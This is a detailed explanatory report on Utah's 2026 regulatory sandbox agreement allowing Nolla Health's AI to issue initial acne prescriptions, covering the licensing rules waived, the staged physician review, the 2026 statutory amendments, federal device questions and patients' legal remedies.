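# Utah's agreement with Nolla Health on AI acne prescribing: legal basis, scope and oversight

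## How prescribing is normally licensed, and what Utah allowed in October 2026

In October 2026 Utah allowed an artificial intelligence (AI) system to issue initial prescriptions for acne. Nolla Health, a New York City company, runs the system through a phone app, Nolla Derm. An adult in Utah with mild to moderate acne fills in a medical questionnaire and scans their face, and the AI either selects a skin treatment or passes the case to a clinician. Physicians approve every prescription at the start of the pilot and review fewer as it goes on. Two state agencies allowed the pilot by signing a regulatory mitigation agreement with the company. The Utah Code defines this as an agreement that permits a participant to use AI despite a law or rule that might impede that use. Utah did not give the AI a medical licence, and the Legislature did not amend the licensing laws for it.

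### Who may prescribe

Utah, like other US states, allows only licensed professionals to prescribe medicine. Most prescribers are physicians, but nurse practitioners, physician assistants and members of a few other professions may also prescribe within limits. The rules are in Title 58 of the Utah Code, which covers occupations and professions. Anyone who practises medicine without a licence commits "unlawful conduct" under that title and risks fines or prosecution.

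To earn a medical licence, a physician must finish medical school, train under supervision in a residency, pass a series of national examinations, and apply to the state, which assesses the person's fitness to practise. After granting the licence, the state can still investigate the physician and suspend or revoke it.

Software cannot obtain a licence through this system because it cannot graduate or complete a residency, and Title 58 has no application for it. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a legal commentary on an earlier Utah pilot, describes the state's licensing and telehealth statutes as assuming that only licensed humans can prescribe. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, gives as the chief legal concern that an AI which makes clinical judgments and prescribes is practising medicine, which the law reserves for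 licensed professionals. Both articles discuss a system that only renewed existing prescriptions. Their point applies more strongly to a first prescription, which requires a diagnosis before a choice of treatment.

A company with a prescribing AI could therefore either have a licensed clinician stand between the software and the pharmacy as the legal prescriber, or persuade the state to relax the rule. Nolla had taken the first approach in most of the United States before it took the second in Utah.

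### Which state body decides what

The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy ("the Office") negotiates these agreements. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Legislature created it in May 2024 to study how people in Utah use AI, recommend changes to the law, and adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular product for a limited, supervised period. Only the Legislature or the agency responsible for a rule can change the rule itself. The Office also cannot grant relief alone, because the head of the agency that regulates the activity must sign as well.

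For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing ("the Division"), which administers and enforces all of Title 58. Its signature matters because the Division would otherwise act against an unlicensed prescriber. It is not a very independent check on the Office, though, because both state signatories belong to the Utah Department of Commerce.

Practising doctors advise the Division on the licensing and conduct of physicians through the Medical Licensing Board. The Board does not sign agreements, and its role in them grew only after it complained. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. In a letter to the Office on April 20, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) said it had learned of that agreement only afterwards. The Division and the Office replied the next day in the Utah Department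 of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), and promised to involve the Board more in vetting proposals. In slides on Doctronic's early results, the State of Utah also asked the Board to help assess how the current pilots were performing.

The Board has since set up an AI Working Group, which meets regularly with the Office. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, staff now present clinical proposals to this group for feedback on risks and treatment protocols, and applicants must revise their proposals in response to comments from the group, outside clinicians and the Division. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that, according to Zach Boyd, the Office's director, members of the Board took part in developing the Nolla pilot. That is an earlier and larger role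 than the Board had with Doctronic, but the Working Group still only gives advice, and the Office and the Division make the decision.

None of these bodies can waive federal law. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system counts as a medical device under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and, if so, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to review it before the pilot began. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agrees that its agreements cover only state law, and it does not think the pilots interfere with the FDA's jurisdiction. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), a July report on Doctronic, said that federal law also technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA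 had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

### Nolla Health before the agreement

"Nolla Health" is a trading name. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, the Division and the company lists the participant as Magic Health, Inc. together with its subsidiary Magic Health Services, LLC. The two companies share the agreement's protections and must jointly meet its obligations.

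Nolla Health began in Norway and entered the American market in September 2025. By its own figures, it had treated more than 50,000 patients in Norway in six months, with one app for acne and another for skin cancer screening, and had cut the time clinicians spent on each patient to a tenth (Nolla Health, 2025). In the same announcement, the company reported raising $4.5 million in an early funding round led by the investment firm General Catalyst and opening its New York headquarters.

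Nolla Health's American acne service opened in more than 40 states at $59 a month. Its AI scanned the skin and tracked changes, and a clinician reviewed each plan before treatment, without a live appointment. The company then shipped specially mixed medicines to patients' homes. As late as August 2026, Nolla still described its service in those states as AI combined with physician oversight. The Utah agreement differs in letting Nolla eventually move the review to after the prescription has been sent.

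### The announcement of October 5

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) summarises a blog post on "AI-powered prescriptions" that Nolla published on October 5, 2026. Utah residents aged 18 or over download Nolla's app, verify their identity, give informed consent, complete a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a first prescription. Patients can message a licensed physician at any time without paying extra, and they check in weekly so that the system can track their progress. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that patients who do not improve move to one of the company's clinicians.

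Utah patients pay from $4.99 a month, which Nolla presents as a discounted rate. It charged $59 in 2025, but the two prices may not cover the same service, since the older one included custom-made medicines and a clinician's review of each plan. Nolla's main argument for the pilot is access to care. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company's chief executive, Luis Wenus, said that AI will matter most where people would otherwise get no care. Boyd told KSL that the state had similar reasons, citing too few health workers, long waits and high prices.

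Nolla also said, according to ABC News, that this is the first pilot in the United States that a state regulator has authorised to let AI issue initial prescriptions. The trade press repeated the claim the same day in the headline *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

The claim depends on the word "initial", because Utah had already announced a different first in January. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presented Doctronic's pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI take part in medical decisions about renewals. The headline of Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) doesn't mention renewals, but the article explains that Doctronic's AI could only refill about 190 common drugs and that a human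 doctor had to write the first prescription.

An AI that renews a prescription starts from a doctor's diagnosis and choice of drug, and has to judge whether the drug is still safe to continue. Nolla's AI assesses patients who may not have been examined by a doctor for acne, so it must grade the acne, rule out the cases it may not treat, and choose a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy classes Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI as refill pilots, and Nolla as a "care pathway" pilot. It places care pathway pilots under closer scrutiny because starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one. The claim is well supported within Utah, since the only other company in the care pathway group, Expect Fitness, offers pelvic floor therapy, not drugs. The claim that no other state had authorised anything similar is Nolla's own statement.

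The agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla expressly grants only regulatory relief and is not a state endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI, although many of the reports used the word "approved". Nolla may publicise the facts of the arrangement, but its advertising may not imply that Utah vouches for the product.

### When the twelve months began

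The agreement runs for twelve months from a "Commencement Date", which is set once Nolla has made the AI available to customers and delivered written notice of this to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The legal relief begins on the same date, provided all parties have signed by then. If Nolla had launched without giving notice, any prescription the AI issued in the meantime would therefore have fallen under the ordinary licensing rules.

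Doctronic's twelve months, by contrast, ran from signature, according to the contract text that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) published. The Office dates that term from October 2025, while Axios put the launch in December, so Doctronic seems to have used up about two months of its year before its service was running. Nolla's clause avoids this and gives the state a full year of live operation to study. However, the public cannot work out when the pilot starts or ends from the contract alone, because both dates depend on a letter from the company.

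That obscurity showed in the first week. The Office keeps a public list of authorised pilots, and on October 5 it reportedly still showed Nolla's period as not started. A day later KSL told its audience that the pilot had begun on Monday and that AI was "now prescribing" for some patients. By October 8 ASCO AI in Oncology was giving October 5, 2027 as the end of the pilot, which implies a start on October 5, 2026. It added that two other pilots new to the state's list, August AI's and Expect Fitness's, had not begun. (The same article also has Nolla launching in September, a date that does not fit a one-year term ending in October and may refer to some earlier step, such as the signing.)

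Nolla most likely opened the service and gave notice on October 5, and the state's list lagged behind. The notice would settle the matter, but neither the company nor the Office appears to have published it. "Now prescribing" also overstates how independent the AI was that week. Under the rules for the opening stage, physicians had to approve anything the AI proposed before it could reach a pharmacy.

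No public report up to early December 2026 gives the pilot's current stage or the number of patients treated. Nolla told ABC News that the first stage would last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, and that each move to the next stage needs written approval from the state. If the first stage began on October 5, the second, in which the AI issues prescriptions before a physician reviews them, could not have begun before November 2. The final stage, in which physicians review only a sample, cannot begin before December 28. On that schedule, the pilot must be in its first or second stage in early December, and slow enrolment or a missed safety target would keep it in the first.

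Utah has also begun to consider what should follow such pilots. On November 24 the Office and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, posted draft language on clinical AI for the Legislature's 2027 session. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes the draft, which has no bill number yet and is open to comment. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates each output before it reaches the patient. Checking afterwards, or checking a sample, would not count. Nolla's system would meet this test in its first stage but not in its second. A system without meaningful review could operate in Utah only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, so an AI like Nolla's would still need a temporary contract.

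## What a regulatory mitigation agreement is and how a company obtains one

Nolla's temporary contract rests on Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act*, which the Legislature passed in 2024 and partly rewrote in 2026. Under the current text, an agreement that lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule" must also include at least one of these terms: a cure period (time to correct a breach before the state imposes a penalty), reduced civil fines, or other conditions fitted to the product, including reports and safeguards.

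These agreements are part of a programme legally named the Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory but usually called Utah's AI sandbox. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator relaxes a rule for one firm and watches what happens, which gives lawmakers evidence for deciding whether to change the rule for everyone. Boyd told KSL that the state could let Nolla run a business model "kind of different from the normal regulations for a little while" and assess whether it was beneficial.

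### Licences, rules, interpretations and endorsements

A licence authorises a person to practise a profession, whereas an agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks. A physician who treats a patient's acne may also treat the eczema beside it. If Nolla's AI did the same, the company would lose its protection for that prescription, because its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy covers only the services described in Schedule B, the company's final proposal and safety protocol. A licence is also harder to revoke, because American courts generally treat it as property and a state must therefore follow a fair procedure first. The Act expressly denies sandbox participants any expectation of such a property right.

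An agreement leaves the rule unchanged for everyone else. In December 2024 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed its first agreement, with ElizaChat, whose mental health chatbot schools could offer to teenagers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence regulatory mitigation agreement with ElizaChat* (2024), the company had 30 days to fix the problem if the app strayed into conversations that require a therapist's licence. Other chatbot companies did not receive this protection. In 2025 the Legislature changed the rules for AI mental health chatbots generally by passing H.B. 452, which the Office supported and which set privacy and disclosure standards.

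The Legislature added joint interpretation agreements to the Act in 2026. The parties use them only to clarify how an existing provision applies to an AI product. Such an agreement might suit a company whose app photographs skin and tracks changes without recommending treatment, if the company is unsure whether this counts as practising medicine. Nolla's AI diagnoses patients and chooses prescription drugs for them, so the company needed more than clarification.

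Under both the Act and Nolla's contract, an agreement is not a state endorsement or approval, but officials have used the word "approved" loosely. The Utah Department of Commerce called Doctronic's pilot "state-approved" in January 2026, although the 2024 Act already contained the disclaimer, and the Office's answers to the public mention "Utah-approved pilots". The Office approves the study of a particular use under stated conditions, but it does not certify that the product is safe or effective.

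### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amending bill was H.B. 320, the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026). Paul A. Cutler was its chief sponsor, and Kirk A. Cullimore, who had also sponsored the 2024 Act, was its Senate sponsor. The bill took effect on May 6, 2026, as Chapter 127 of that year's laws.

The words "despite a law or rule" come from this bill. The Utah Code's *General Provisions* (2024) defined a regulatory mitigation agreement only by its parties. It separately defined "regulatory mitigation" as a list of terms: when a company might owe restitution to users, any cure period, any reduced civil fines, and "other terms tailored to identified issues" of the technology. The list did not expressly permit a company to do what a law forbade. Doctronic signed its agreement under this wording in October 2025.

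There is a good argument that the older Act gave the power by implication. The 2024 section on agreements, reproduced in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements* (2025), kept a participant subject to all requirements "not expressly waived or modified" by its agreement. That phrase would make little sense if agreements could not waive requirements. The last item in the list was also broad enough to include a waiver. At least one news report from December 2024, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs first regulatory mitigation agreement*, described such agreements as possible sources of "limited exemptions from existing laws".

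But a court could have read the list more narrowly. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in the light of the specific items before it, and here the specific items all concern what happens to a company after something has gone wrong. The 2024 eligibility test pointed the same way. It weighed consumer benefits against the risks of "mitigated enforcement of regulations", which suggests that the rule still applies and the state merely enforces it less strictly. (The phrase is still in the Act.)

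ElizaChat's cure period clearly fit the 2024 definition, but Doctronic's agreement fit it less clearly. According to *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*, a commentary by the law firm Polsinelli, the Division promised in several places not to take enforcement action against unlawful conduct as long as Doctronic kept to the terms. Such a promise can be valid even if the conduct remains unlawful, and agencies usually have some discretion over when to enforce a law. The 2024 definition therefore probably supported the Division's promise, but it was a much weaker basis for claiming that Doctronic's AI could lawfully renew prescriptions.

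The same doubt doesn't apply to Nolla's agreement. It cites section numbers that H.B. 320 introduced, so the parties evidently wrote it with the new definition in mind. It is less clear whether legislators thought they were creating a power or confirming one. The bill's official summary mentions only that it "defines terms" and modifies the provisions on agreements.

H.B. 320 also moved the programme from testing towards ordinary use. Legislators replaced "development" with "responsible deployment" in the programme's statement of purpose. Counsel Stack's *Participation in Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory* (2026) reproduces the section that required companies to sign a separate participation agreement to enter the programme. Legislators abolished that agreement. They also required the Office to audit participants regularly, but deleted its duty to work with them on benchmarks and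 assess the outcomes. The Office still negotiates benchmarks, although the statute no longer expressly requires it to.

### Which terms the statute requires

Every agreement must now specify five things:

- limits on the scope of the AI's use
- the safeguards the company must put in place
- the legal relief granted
- any disclosures the company must make to consumers
- the reports the company must supply for the Office's audits

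The 2024 Act required an agreement to specify only the limits on the product's use, the safeguards and the regulatory relief. H.B. 320 added disclosures and reports to these requirements but loosened the one on scope. Under the older text, the limits had to include the number and types of users and the places where they could use the product. The current text makes these details optional by introducing them with "which may include", so an agreement could satisfy the Act without capping the number of patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox* still presents these details as required in every agreement.

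The Act mostly fixes the headings and leaves the parties to negotiate what goes under them.

| Subject | What the Act fixes | What the parties can negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Some limit on the use of the AI | Tasks, types and number of users, places |
| Safeguards | A statement of the safeguards | Which safeguards, benchmarks and stages of review |
| Relief | A statement of the relief | A waiver, a cure period, lower fines or a combination |
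| Disclosures | A statement of any required disclosures | Content and timing, subject to the Office's rules |
| Reports | Enough reporting for the Office's audits | Measures and frequency |
| Duration | No more than 12 months at first | Start date, or a shorter period |
| Termination | The Office's power to end the agreement at any time | Nothing that would remove this power |

A company may propose safety benchmarks during negotiation, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the regulating agency must approve them before anyone signs the agreement. The Office also insists on some terms that the Act doesn't mention. For instance, it has excluded controlled substances from every prescribing pilot so far, and it requires participants to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI. An applicant may find these terms as hard to negotiate as the statutory ones,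 but the Office could change them without the Legislature's approval.

### How the contract is put together

*Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's guide for healthcare applicants, describes a typical agreement as a main body and two schedules. The main body names the parties, sets the term and states the general obligations. Schedule A explains the legal relief. Schedule B contains the company's extended proposal, which the Office publishes after removing confidential material. Polsinelli describes Doctronic's agreement as having six pages of terms and 18 pages of schedules, including a third schedule for the drug list. Most of the practical detail is therefore in the schedules, and the company writes the first draft of the longest, Schedule B.

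Schedule B is binding because the main body of the agreement requires Nolla to follow the schedule's methods and safety protocols. All the parties must sign a written amendment to change the schedule. But the main body's general obligations, on matters such as technical capacity, safeguards and data security, apply unless the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy "determines otherwise in writing". Read literally, this lets the Office relax them without the Division's signature, though it could not remove anything that the Act itself requires.

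### Who is eligible

An applicant must satisfy the Office that it has the technical expertise to run the AI responsibly, enough money to meet its obligations, and an effective plan to monitor and minimise the risks. It must also show that the test's scale, scope and duration are appropriately limited given those risks, and that the product offers "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks" from relaxed enforcement.

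To pass the test of benefits, a company need only show that the benefits *may* outweigh the risks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a stricter test in its plain-language guide to the sandbox, under which the likely benefits must outweigh the risks. The Office can hold applicants to that standard because no company has a right to an agreement. The Utah Admin. Code's *Regulatory Mitigation* (2024), rules the Office adopted in July 2024, allowed it to deny an application "for any lawful reason". The rules also required a fee, an application form and registration as a business in at least one state, whereas Nolla's contract requires registration in Utah.

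### The eight steps to a signature

Under the 2024 rules, companies were to apply during "an open call period" (Utah Admin. Code, *Program Application Procedures*, 2025). In practice, the Office now asks interested companies to email it. Its guide for healthcare products lists eight steps, beginning with an informal conversation that either the company or the Office may start.

The company next submits a proposal of two to ten pages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* lists the questions it should answer, including which Utah statutes cause "friction" for the product, what relief the company wants, and what evidence there is that the product works. The company must also state whether minors, pregnant patients or other vulnerable groups can use the product, and how the pilot would return to an earlier phase if results worsened.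 The Office then reviews the proposal. In the third step, it meets with the company to discuss the proposal and brings in the relevant agencies.

The extended proposal, usually 20 to 50 pages, is the main basis for the Office's decision. It covers the clinical scope, the technology, the rollout and the monitoring. Office staff read it first and, if it meets their expectations, send it to outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public health experience, including members of the relevant agencies and licensing boards. The Office and the company then meet to discuss the findings, and the company may have to revise the proposal.

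This outside review is probably the most important check on a company's medical claims before launch, but the Act doesn't guarantee it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must consult the relevant agencies about an agreement's terms, but it can choose whether to consult outside experts about an applicant's eligibility. An applicant can also pass review with some safeguards not yet in place. The Office generally accepts a concrete commitment to add a safeguard later, and it will consider an explanation of why one is infeasible.

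In the sixth step, the company demonstrates the product or gives the Office access to a test version. Staff "red-team" it, deliberately trying to make it fail. The Office prefers a test version for products that interact directly with consumers or use generative AI, because reviewers can work at their own pace and repeat tests. A company whose product includes generative AI must also supply the cases from its own red-teaming. All applicants submit their customer agreement, privacy policy and insurance policy.

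The two sides negotiate the draft contract only after that. They write Schedule A together, choosing among exemptions, capped penalties, cure periods and safe harbours (protection from state enforcement for a company that follows the agreed standards), and finalise Schedule B. The eighth step is signing, which the guide describes as done by "both parties", although the agency head must sign too. The 2024 text referred only to "relevant agencies", so H.B. 320 placed the decision with the official in charge.

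### What is known of Nolla's application

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says its staff examined the two care pathway proposals, from Nolla and Expect Fitness, before they went to outside clinicians and the licensing boards. Staff looked at the AI's role, the relief requested and the clinical risks.

This account is general and omits much that an outsider would need to judge the review, including the application date, the reviewers' names and comments, and what Nolla had to change. The Office says that most applicants go through several rounds of revision but does not say how many Nolla needed. Fadul told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but KSL's report does not explain how Nolla tested them or whether state reviewers examined the results.

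The Office has since announced that third-party evaluators it approves will also vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. Nolla's application probably did not go through this step, since the Office describes it as applying to proposals "moving forward".

### Extension and termination

The initial demonstration period may last up to 12 months. The Office may then grant up to two extensions of 12 months each, for a maximum of three years. The 2024 Act allowed only one extension. A company must apply for an extension at least 30 days before the current period ends, and the Office must decide before that period ends. If Nolla's pilot began on October 5, 2026, the company would have to apply by early September 2027, and the last possible extension would end in October 2029.

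The Office expects an annual report by the end of the eleventh month, in which the company can justify an extension or ask for a change in the law. Under the 2024 rules in the Utah Admin. Code, the Office could base its decision on an extension on whether the company's participation had helped the programme, whether more time would produce further learning, and whether new AI legislation was imminent. The list does not name safety, but the Office may consider "any other relevant factor". The Act's section on extensions mentions only the Office and does not expressly require the head of the Division to sign again.

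The Office can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. The Act gives this power only to the Office, although the Office needs the agency head's consent to grant relief. When an agreement ends, the ordinary rules apply to the company again. A company that breaks the law or the agreement risks immediate removal from the programme and the usual civil and criminal penalties.

The Act's provisions on agreements could also expire before Nolla's first year ends. The data file that the Utah Legislature (2026) published with H.B. 320 gives those provisions an end date of July 1, 2027, about three months before that year is due to end. Counsel Stack (2024) likewise lists the original section on agreements as subject to a sunset clause, so it lapses unless legislators renew it.

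If a change in the law affects whether a term of the contract is enforceable, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may require an amendment, and the existing relief continues until the parties sign it. If they cannot agree, the contract ends when the new law takes effect or when they accept that no amendment is possible, whichever is later. This clause probably could not preserve the relief for long if the Office no longer had statutory power to grant it. The Legislature can avoid the problem by renewing the Act in its 2027 session. The draft that the Office and Shallenberger posted in November assumes that these agreements will continue, so its drafters presumably expect a renewal.

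## Which licensing rules Utah agrees not to enforce, and who answers for harm

The Division promises not to enforce certain licensing rules over the AI's acne prescriptions while the agreement lasts, provided that Nolla keeps to its terms. The AI does not receive a licence. Slides from the State of Utah mention licensing an AI only as a long-term hypothesis, in which the AI would complete FDA-evaluated training and a state-monitored "digital residency".

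Schedule A lists the rules. Utah wrote its first Schedule A for a prescribing AI in the Doctronic contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. It is a precedent for Nolla's agreement, but some of the wording must differ because Doctronic's AI only renews prescriptions, whereas Nolla's diagnoses acne and starts treatment. The basic form is probably the same, because the Office also describes its agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, as a waiver of specific enforcement actions by the Division.

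### The rules in Doctronic's Schedule A

| Rule | What it normally does | Relief for Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful conduct (Utah Code 58-1-501 and a related administrative rule) | Forbids practising a licensed profession without a licence | No action over renewals that the AI authorises |
| Telehealth (Utah Code 26B-4-704 and a related administrative rule) | Sets the duties of clinicians who treat patients remotely | No action if the AI meets an adapted version of those duties |
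| Unlawful and unprofessional conduct by clinicians (several sections of Title 58) | Lets the Division discipline licensed professionals | No action against a clinician whose only role is to be the named prescriber |

The ban on unlicensed practice is the main obstacle to AI prescribing. The Utah Code's *Unlawful and Unprofessional Conduct* applies the ban to "any person" who practises, attempts to practise or claims to practise a licensed profession without a licence or an exemption. Software is not a person in law, so the Division would have to act against the company that runs it. A more recent version of the clause, reproduced by Counsel Stack, makes an exception for behavioural health technicians but not for AI. Legislators could add one, but without it, a company with a prescribing AI needs the Division's promise not to enforce the ban.

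The same subsection forbids anyone to impersonate another licensee or practise under a false name. Someone could argue that an AI breaks this rule when it sends prescriptions under a physician's name. Doctronic's relief covers the whole subsection, so the Division has also agreed not to enforce this rule for authorised renewals.

The telehealth rules assume that a licensed clinician is treating the patient. Doctronic's AI must meet most of the same duties, but Schedule A adapts several of them to software:

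- The AI complies with the rules on taking a patient's history, and on relying on a history the patient supplies, if it follows the workflow in Schedule B.
- It complies with the rule on referrals if it follows the company's protocols for passing cases to a human.
- It does not have to generate, keep and provide medical records under the telehealth law.
- The subsection that requires a licence in good standing does not apply to it.

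Nolla probably needed similar relief. Fahey, a health lawyer writing about an earlier Utah bill, H.B. 152, explained that it would outlaw prescribing through asynchronous telehealth alone. In asynchronous care, the patient sends information for a clinician to review later. Nolla's patients complete a questionnaire and scan their faces, and they need not speak to anyone before the app proposes a treatment. The company could argue that a scan gives it more information than a patient's own account, but it would be safer with an express promise from the Division.

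The relief doesn't cover a company's other business. Doctronic also sells video visits with physicians, and the ordinary rules apply to those in full. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is limited in the same way, so the company could not use it to offer its Norwegian skin cancer screening app in Utah.

### Whether the AI's use becomes lawful

Descriptions of the relief differ in a legally important way. JD Supra said Doctronic's AI could "legally issue" routine refills. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a reply to the Medical Licensing Board, said the programme lets the state temporarily waive regulatory requirements. But the central promise in Doctronic's Schedule A is only that the Division "will forgo any enforcement action for unlawful conduct".

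Doctronic can point to another sentence in Schedule A, under which it "may" use its AI to authorise renewals. This reads more like permission, so the contract supports both interpretations.

Nolla can also rely on the 2026 definition in the Utah Code. Even if Nolla's Schedule A repeats Doctronic's language about enforcement, the company can argue that, under the statute, Utah's promise not to enforce a licensing rule counts as permission.

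A promise not to enforce gives a company less protection than permission would, which could matter if another public body objected. The Division signed the agreement, but the attorney general and county prosecutors did not. Doctronic's contract expressly preserves the legal remedies of the state and its subdivisions "other than the Division". A prosecutor who wanted to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice could argue that the Division's promise bound only the Division, though this is unlikely while the state supports the pilot.

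Whether the agreement makes the AI's use lawful could also affect a patient's lawsuit, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence. If the use remains unlawful, an injured patient might cite the missing licence. Otherwise, the patient would have to show that the treatment itself was careless.

### The physician named on the prescription

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, every prescription in these pilots goes to the pharmacy under a human physician's licence and National Provider Identifier (NPI), the number that identifies a clinician throughout the American health system. The Office calls this physician the "medical prescriber of record" and says the physician's role is to oversee the AI.

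Whether "the AI prescribes" depends partly on the stage. In Nolla's first stage, physicians approve each prescription before it goes out, so they prescribe in the ordinary legal sense and the AI makes a recommendation. Later, the AI can choose a drug and send the order before any physician has looked at the case. The order still carries a physician's name, but the physician has approved such orders only in general and in advance. For the refill pilots, the Office says that a physician approves every refill "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI.

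Similarly, a physician can sign a standing order that lets nurses vaccinate anyone who meets certain criteria, without the physician seeing each patient. However, the nurse can also lose a licence. When an AI carries out the protocol, only the physician can lose one, and Doctronic's Schedule A largely removes that risk.

Under that schedule, the Division will not discipline a clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and does not deal directly with a patient or another healthcare provider. The protection covers the rules on unlicensed practice and unprofessional conduct. This is hard to reconcile with the Office's public assurance that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". The standards still apply to anything else these clinicians do, but in Doctronic's case the Division has agreed not to enforce them against clinicians just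 for being named as the prescriber. Nolla's physicians may have different terms.

(Doctronic's list of waived sections also contains an apparent mistake. It cites the provision for physicians as 59-67-502, although the licensing laws are in Title 58 and Title 59 deals with taxation. The attached link leads to the right section, so a court would probably treat the number as a typing error.)

Legally, the company issues the prescription through its AI, under a physician's name and licence. The headline of Vohnoutka (2026), *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, is accurate that there is no doctor's visit, but a doctor is still involved, especially in the first stage.

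The physician's name also helps at the pharmacy, because a pharmacist normally needs an order from someone with authority to prescribe. Doctronic's Schedule A does not expressly protect pharmacists who fill an order that turns out to be invalid. Doctronic agreed to tell pharmacists which renewals came from its AI. The physician's name alone would not show whether a physician had looked at the case.

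Utah's promise has no force in other states. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a law firm's commentary on the Doctronic pilot, asks whether existing definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI unless legislators have expressly authorised it, and whether a pharmacy in another state may fill an AI-issued order. The same question would arise if a Nolla patient from Utah tried to collect a cream in Idaho or Nevada. In the first stage, the pharmacist could rely on a physician's actual approval, but in later stages the answer would depend on whether the other state accepted approval through a protocol.

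### Federal law and the FDA

Nolla remains subject to every federal, state and local law that its agreement does not expressly waive or modify, including any that change during the pilot. The law professor Sara Gerke raised the most important federal question, which is whether Nolla's software is a medical device. As Dinsmore explains, states regulate the practice of medicine, but the FDA regulates devices marketed to diagnose, treat or prevent disease and may require clearance or approval before a company sells them.

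Whether its software counts as a medical device is a harder question for Nolla than for Doctronic. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. The exclusion is meant for tools whose reasoning a health professional can check, and it does not cover software that analyses medical images. Nolla's AI scans patients' faces to help diagnose a skin disease, and in the later stages it acts before a professional has checked its reasoning. It therefore seems unlikely to qualify for the exclusion, though the FDA would have to consider what the software does and how Nolla markets it.

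The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy does not require FDA clearance for entry. Its guide for healthcare applicants mentions clearance as one possible form of evidence that a product works, alongside academic literature and testing before launch. The Office says it coordinates with federal partners and that its agreements complement federal authority, but a product still needs FDA clearance if federal law requires it.

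Nolla's contract leaves this risk with the company. Except for matters covered by the state's relief, Nolla must obtain every permit, licence and permission that its activities require from other government agencies, and show them to the Office on request. If the FDA decided that the AI needed clearance and Nolla did not have it, Nolla would breach the contract as well as federal law, and could lose its protection under state law.

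So far the federal government has shown little interest in stopping such pilots. According to Dinsmore, the FDA has deferred to state frameworks when state law authorised the conduct, and in early 2026 it declined to comment on Doctronic. By July, the Associated Press was reporting signs that the agency did not plan to intervene. Dinsmore also noted that the US Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, had asked the public to comment by February 23, 2026 on how it could speed up the adoption of AI in clinical care.

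These signals make federal action against Nolla less likely, but they concern a system that renews prescriptions. An AI that diagnoses from images raises a more familiar question for the FDA. The FDA's restraint also gives Nolla less protection than Utah's, because the FDA has no agreement with Nolla that it would have to end before changing its position.

### Patients' right to sue

Utah has not made Nolla immune from lawsuits. In its public answers, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that agreements limit only the state's administrative enforcement, do not provide a "liability shield", and leave patients with all their traditional civil, criminal and malpractice remedies. Nolla's contract is more qualified than both this statement and Doctronic's contract.

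| Subject | Doctronic's contract | Nolla's contract | The Office's public answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered by the clause preserving remedies | Harm from any action of the AI | Physical harm from using the AI | All traditional remedies |
| Limits on that clause | None for patients | Excludes matters related to the relief and claims under waived or modified laws | None mentioned |
| User terms | No specific ban on disclaimers | May not disclaim or limit liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs | May not "broadly" disclaim liability for medical harm |

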